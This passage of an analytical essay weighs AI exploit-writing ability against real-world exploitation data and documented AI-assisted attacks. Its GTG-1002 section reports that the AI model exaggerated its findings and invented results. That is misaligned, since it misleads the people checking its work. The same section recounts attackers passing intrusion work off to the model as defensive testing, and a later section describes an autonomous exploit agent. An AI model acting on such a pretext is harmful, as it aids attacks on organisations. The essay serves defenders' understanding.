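Every developer can train on the same public exploits, so those exploits alone can't explain why the best closed models wrote 20 full exploits and Kimi K3 wrote none. The closed models may be better at reasoning, programming and long tasks. Their developers may also have private training data and practice environments that Moonshot lacks.

Some evidence points clearly to general ability. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at length instead of barely at all, its success rate on a sample of CyberGym tasks rose from 7.7% to 22.0%. The model had the same training and the same information, so lack of knowledge can't have caused the extra failures when it reasoned less. The newer Qwen models also made more tool calls on the hardest tasks, with a median of 72 per run for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 166 for Qwen3.6. García-Carrasco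 and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained the newer models to reason for longer, and that the extra effort went into checking and repairing inputs.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether models did better on flaws that were already public when their training data ended, and found no significant difference for any of the four models they examined. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, triggered 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 triggered 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, but there were only 142 newer flaws, so the gap could be chance. These results suggest that a model doesn't need to have seen the record of a particular flaw to trigger it, but they don't show that it could trigger flaws without the other records from which it learned what flaws look like.

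General programming skill isn't enough, either. Wang and colleagues tested three 32-billion-parameter models that their developers had fine-tuned to repair ordinary software, and none triggered more than 2% of the flaws. Learning one kind of programming task very well may have made the models worse at others.

The best evidence that data still matter comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Woodward and Rogoyski write that, over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in the centre's simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. But by March 2026 they still did much worse in phases for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering. They also did worse when they had to manage several processes at once, which depends more on general ability.

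If a shortage of training data was holding models back in reverse engineering, that limit may not have lasted long. GPT-5.5 came out the next month. According to Digital Today, it took under 11 minutes in AISI's tests to solve a reverse-engineering task that could take a human expert about 12 hours. One task isn't enough to show that the weakness has gone, and OpenAI may have fixed it with better data rather than better general ability.

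Data could also explain why Kimi K3 trails. The Decoder suggests that it may trail because of distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. Closed models often refuse to write exploits, so their answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little exploit development. A model trained on those answers could become a good programmer without learning how to turn a crash into control of a browser. If that is right, the scarce data are records of a strong model developing exploits, which developers of closed models can keep private.

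Outsiders can't easily separate these explanations, because developers rarely disclose how much security material they train on. Wang and colleagues note that the makers of Claude, Kimi and GLM report CyberGym scores when they release models, which gives them a reason to train those models on similar tasks.

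## What real attacks show about attackers' limits

A model that writes exploits is of little use to an attacker who already has enough of them. Exploit-DB and Metasploit provide exploits for free, but intruders use only a small fraction of publicly known flaws. The flaws they choose, and the few well-documented attacks in which AI did much of the work, give some idea of what else attackers need.

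### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck uses its own decoy machines and dozens of outside sources to catalogue flaws that attackers have exploited. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws whose first known exploitation came between January and June 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVE records grew by 45%. The exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of the records published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

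The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Attackers seemed to be getting faster because the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

These figures are compatible because the median also depends on older flaws. Of the 884 flaws in VulnCheck (2026) that attackers first exploited in 2025, 38% were less than a month old and 26% were more than two years old. If exploitation was spread evenly between day 31 and day 120, attackers had exploited about 45% of the 2025 flaws by day 80, compared with 50% in 2026. That difference of five percentage points is about 27 of the 495 flaws, so a small change in behaviour could have produced the large drop in the median.

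The choice of catalogue matters more. Rapid7 (2026) reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. But CISA lists far fewer flaws than VulnCheck. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

Google's count is much lower than VulnCheck's. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, by Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee, covers January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security, Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws by the end of August, more than the 127 in all of 2025.

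| | VulnCheck | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to June 2026 | January to August 2026 |
| Exploited flaws | 495, of any age | 141, apparently only flaws disclosed in the period |
| Compared with | CVE records published in the period | Flaws disclosed in the period |
| Rate | 1.4% | 0.23% |

VulnCheck's rate is higher partly because it divides old and new exploited flaws by new records alone. Counting only the 200 or so flaws exploited within a month of publication makes it more like Google's. If 495 is 1.4% of the total, there were about 35,400 new records, so the rate becomes:

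200 / 35,400 ≈ 0.6%

That is still more than twice Google's rate, even though some of the flaws in Google's count had been public for eight months. Differences in coverage probably explain the rest of the gap. Patchstack and Wordfence, which specialise in the website software WordPress, were the first to report 90 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, and Google may not follow many attacks on small WordPress plug-ins.

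Both catalogues omit attacks that nobody noticed and flaws that have no identifier. They also count flaws rather than victims. A flaw that one spy used against one ministry counts as much as one that criminals used against 100,000 servers, so attacks could increase greatly while the count stays steady.

### Do attackers avoid the flaws that AI finds?

Garrity also tracked 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had discovered with AI, of which attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%). The list combines Garrity's own record of Anthropic's discoveries with data from a research group at Berkeley, according to Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026). Garrity compares the 1.3% with the overall rate of 1.4% and sees no sign that attackers are more likely to target flaws discovered with AI.

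That comparison is weak because the 1.3% is the share of a particular group of flaws that attackers exploited, while the 1.4% includes exploitation of flaws from years earlier. A better comparison is the 0.6% of new flaws exploited within a month, although some of the AI-discovered flaws had been public for longer than that. AI-discovered flaws could therefore be about twice as likely to be exploited as others of the same age. With only 14 cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

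There is some reason to expect a higher rate. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of this difference to researchers pointing their AI agents at important software. One such agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support products, which technicians use to control other people's computers. One group of intruders was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within seven days. Google calls such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

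Anthropic's discoveries so far provide little evidence about attackers. The company reported 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 published CVE records to them, and attackers had exploited one of those vulnerabilities. Attackers can't learn about the unpublished findings from the public record, so that one case can only be compared with the 126 published ones.

### The work-averse attacker

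*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2022), by Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams, offers an economic explanation for the low rates. Developing a reliable exploit has a large fixed upfront cost, so an attacker who already has a working one will keep using it until enough owners have patched that a new one is worth developing. The paper predicts that mass attackers will mostly exploit one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and adopt new ones slowly. Its data on mass attacks support all three predictions.

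A simplified version of the choice fits on one line. Suppose an attacker can reach N machines and earns v from each break-in. The old exploit works on a share s₁ of the machines, a new one would work on a share s₂, and the new one costs C to develop. Switching pays if:

N · v · (s₂ − s₁) > C

With 20,000 machines, $1 per break-in and an increase from 30% to 40%, the new exploit earns an extra $2,000. An attacker who would have to spend $5,000 on it keeps the old one. At about $25, the median cost that Anyday Security reported for its AI-made exploits, the attacker switches. (The other figures are invented.)

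Under this model, therefore, cheap AI exploits should bring more n-days into use, and sooner, but they don't increase N or v. The attacker still has to find vulnerable machines, reach them from servers that defenders haven't blocked, stay unnoticed long enough to take something, and turn it into money. An attacker who can't sell the family photographs stolen with one exploit for Mantel, the picture-frame program, gains nothing from a second exploit.

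Google's figures give the prediction some support. The average number of exploited flaws it counted each month rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Zero-days rose from eight to 11 a month, while the rest, presumably n-days, rose from about 2.5 to about 7. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the company attributes the growth to rapid exploitation of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and published proofs of concept than to search for unknown flaws.

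*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that exploitation of flaws Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months. But attackers also had more flaws to choose from, as new disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. VulnCheck's figure for the first month after publication stayed flat, which suggests there was no general acceleration, at least up to June.

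The zero-day figures are also hard to interpret. Google recorded 22 in August 2026, and without that month the year's monthly average would be only nine or ten. Annual totals vary a good deal too. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025.

Some attackers are clearly willing to pay for new exploits. A VulnCheck press release (VulnCheck, 2026) states that 56.4% of the flaws it linked to ransomware for 2025 first came to light because attackers were using them as zero-days. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit by January 2026. This doesn't refute the work-averse model, which is about mass attacks. A ransomware gang can earn millions from one company, so v is large enough to justify a high C. But keeping public exploits scarce would have done little to stop these gangs.

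### An espionage campaign with an AI operator

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the best-known AI-assisted operation, which it calls GTG-1002. The company had detected the campaign two months earlier and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of Anthropic's account, the group built a harness around the company's coding agent and passed the work off to the model as defensive security testing. The agent then scouted about 30 organisations, looked for flaws and exploited them, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

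Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, built the harness and made the decisions at a few important points. Outside analysts described the tools as unsophisticated and largely open source. The harness was new in how it coordinated these tools and how many targets it could handle at once.

The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work, which limits how much time the automation can save. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole operation becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Anthropic's estimate of 80–90% would make it five to ten times as fast if the estimate measures hours of work, which it may not. A more reliable model can raise that limit because people would have less to check, but a faster model can't.

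The state-sponsored group could presumably afford skilled staff and its own exploits, yet it chose common tools and a commercial model. One likely reason is that the AI let a few operators work on many targets. More exploit data would not obviously have helped with the invented results, because language models in general tend to make things up.

### From a patch to a break-in with nobody watching

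A year later, Google found an operation that needed less human help. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a system called exploit_agent, found on a server that someone had left open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system compares popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. Researchers had done most of this in the laboratory, but Google says it had never before seen attackers do it "without a human in the loop".

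The server also held stolen data and scripts for guessing passwords and planting webshells, which are hidden back doors on web servers. One file had comments in Russian, one of which described the system as a pilot. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Kelli Vanderlee of Google said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first case Google had identified in which language models automated the discovery, the exploit and the break-in.

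Press accounts of the finding give no victim count or success rate. It is also unclear how much of the stolen data came from AI-written exploits and how much from guessed passwords. Still, the system's existence shows that some attackers will bother to build such a thing, which resolves one of the doubts about laboratory tests.

An AI has much less to read for an n-day than for a zero-day, as Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains. An n-day attack also needs no archive of exploits. An attack on Mantel would need versions 2.3 and 2.4 and a list of frames that still run 2.3.

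Attackers also give AI models older public vulnerability data. The Next Web reports that the North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVE records and check proofs of concept. In August, other attackers targeted customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print-management software, using language models to test known vulnerabilities and compile lists of targets for a campaign against hundreds of organisations. In both cases the attackers put public data into prompts, and neither account mentions special training.

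### What still gets in the way

Much of this activity is easy to notice. Several groups have used free AI frameworks made for penetration testers, and the FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX, on 13 November. Google says such frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, mentions that they leave noisy traces even when they succeed. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had made a similar observation about AI attacks. Being noticed matters much more to a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year than to a criminal who needs ten minutes and has thousands of other targets.

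Attackers also make mistakes in carrying out their plans. In May 2026 Google reported its first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular tool for managing computers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group planned to use it on a large scale, but that its own implementation errors probably interfered. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker patched it. The group apparently gained little from the exploit, even though no public archive contained it.

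Good models cost money to use, and some attackers steal access to them. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders broke into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI services. The companies' bills sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day. Underground shops resell such access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Stolen access is unreliable, though. One network of hijacked computers made millions of requests with leaked credentials, but the credentials were revoked after about 24 hours.

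Low-budget intruders may be short of victims. One of the scripts on the exploit_agent server removed webshells that other attackers had planted, which suggests that several groups were breaking into the same websites. If so, another exploit for the same software would mainly give them another way to compete for those websites. An exploit for different software would be more useful to them, and a system for reading patches can provide one.

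The oldest obstacle to attackers is a well-maintained system. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the AI campaigns observed so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, and that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, similarly says that attackers still target known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale. The BeyondTrust case shows that sound security now requires very fast patching, since a company that patched after a week might already have had intruders.

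### Has anyone attacked with a narrow specialist?

None of these accounts confirms the use of a narrow fine-tuned model. GTG-1002 used Anthropic's commercial agent, and a Chinese-linked group used Google's Gemini to study router firmware. The exploit_agent case comes closest to an exception, because the tool was connected to several models, some running on the operator's own computers. Press reports of Google's finding don't identify these local models. One could be fine-tuned for security, or they could all be ordinary open-weight models.

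The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence because investigators would have trouble recognising one. Anthropic could study GTG-1002's requests because they passed through its service. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop leaves no records with an AI company, and the victim's logs contain commands but not which model wrote them. Known cases will therefore tend to involve commercial models, regardless of which models attackers use most.

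Suppose, for illustration, that ten operations had used a narrow specialist model and investigators had a one-in-ten chance of recognising it each time. They would have had about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing all ten. They would be less likely to miss all of a few dozen, so the lack of reported cases is some evidence against widespread use but hardly any against occasional use.

The market in stolen access to frontier models is a better hint that free specialist models don't work as well. If a free specialist on a cheap computer were as good, fewer criminals should want to pay for a frontier model. This fits the laboratory results, in which general models usually beat specialists at writing exploits. But many buyers probably want the access for fraud, spam or ordinary programming, so their purchases are weak evidence of what the best intruders use. Investigators could provide stronger evidence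 by publishing the names and training history of the local models they find on seized or exposed servers.

### Who gains from open records and faster discovery?

Garrity thinks giving defenders access to better models currently strengthens software more than attackers' access weakens it. He describes the effect of AI on exploitation as "real but modest". Defenders can find and fix a flaw before anyone attacks, and the low exploitation rates are consistent with that. But his data end in June, before the PaperCut campaign, August's 22 zero-days and the discovery of exploit_agent. VulnCheck also sells information about which flaws attackers exploit, so it benefits if customers believe most flaws can wait.

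In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google's deSouza (2026) predicts that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but only after a dangerous period in which attackers can use AI models' abilities on software that nobody has hardened yet. Google sells security services, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The argument is still sound, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's owners install the patch.

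Patching is slow and seems to be getting slower. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as summarised by the security company Tenable (2026), found that the median time to patch had risen from 32 to 43 days. In 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, which was the most common method. The other 69% began in other ways, such as with a stolen password, and better exploits make no difference to those. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* adds that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, and that even the best-run programmes had 60–70% open after a week.

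Faster exploits matter most to people who patch promptly, because they used to be safe. Suppose attackers once needed 14 days to turn Mantel's patch into an exploit and now need one. An owner who updates after three days used to avoid exposure entirely, but is now exposed for two days. Someone who takes 43 days to update was already exposed for 29 days, and that rises to 42. CISA's latest directive recommends patching within as little as three days when the danger is greatest. A few years ago, only the very fastest attackers would have beaten that deadline.

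When more flaws are discovered, more also wait for a patch. The average number of known flaws waiting equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average wait in days. A company that gets 100 relevant flaws a month and fixes each in 32 days has about 107 open at any time. If the monthly number doubles and the wait rises to 43 days, it has about 287. The waits are Verizon's medians, treated here as averages, and the 100 is invented. The company may eventually be safer because each flaw it fixes is gone, but until then an intruder has more flaws to choose from.

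Companies have a queue of flaws to fix, which is a reason to keep exploit records open. Catalogues like VulnCheck's and CISA's help them decide what to fix first, and these catalogues depend on people sharing what they see. Secrecy would hinder attackers mainly when they target closed software, and the owners of that software would know less about what to fix.

AI also threatens the quality of public exploit data. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of proofs of concept that didn't work appeared online. Defenders had to check them one by one, and attackers had to sort through them too. Both could automatically test each file against an unpatched copy of PHP and discard the failures, but defenders also had to find and update every affected server.
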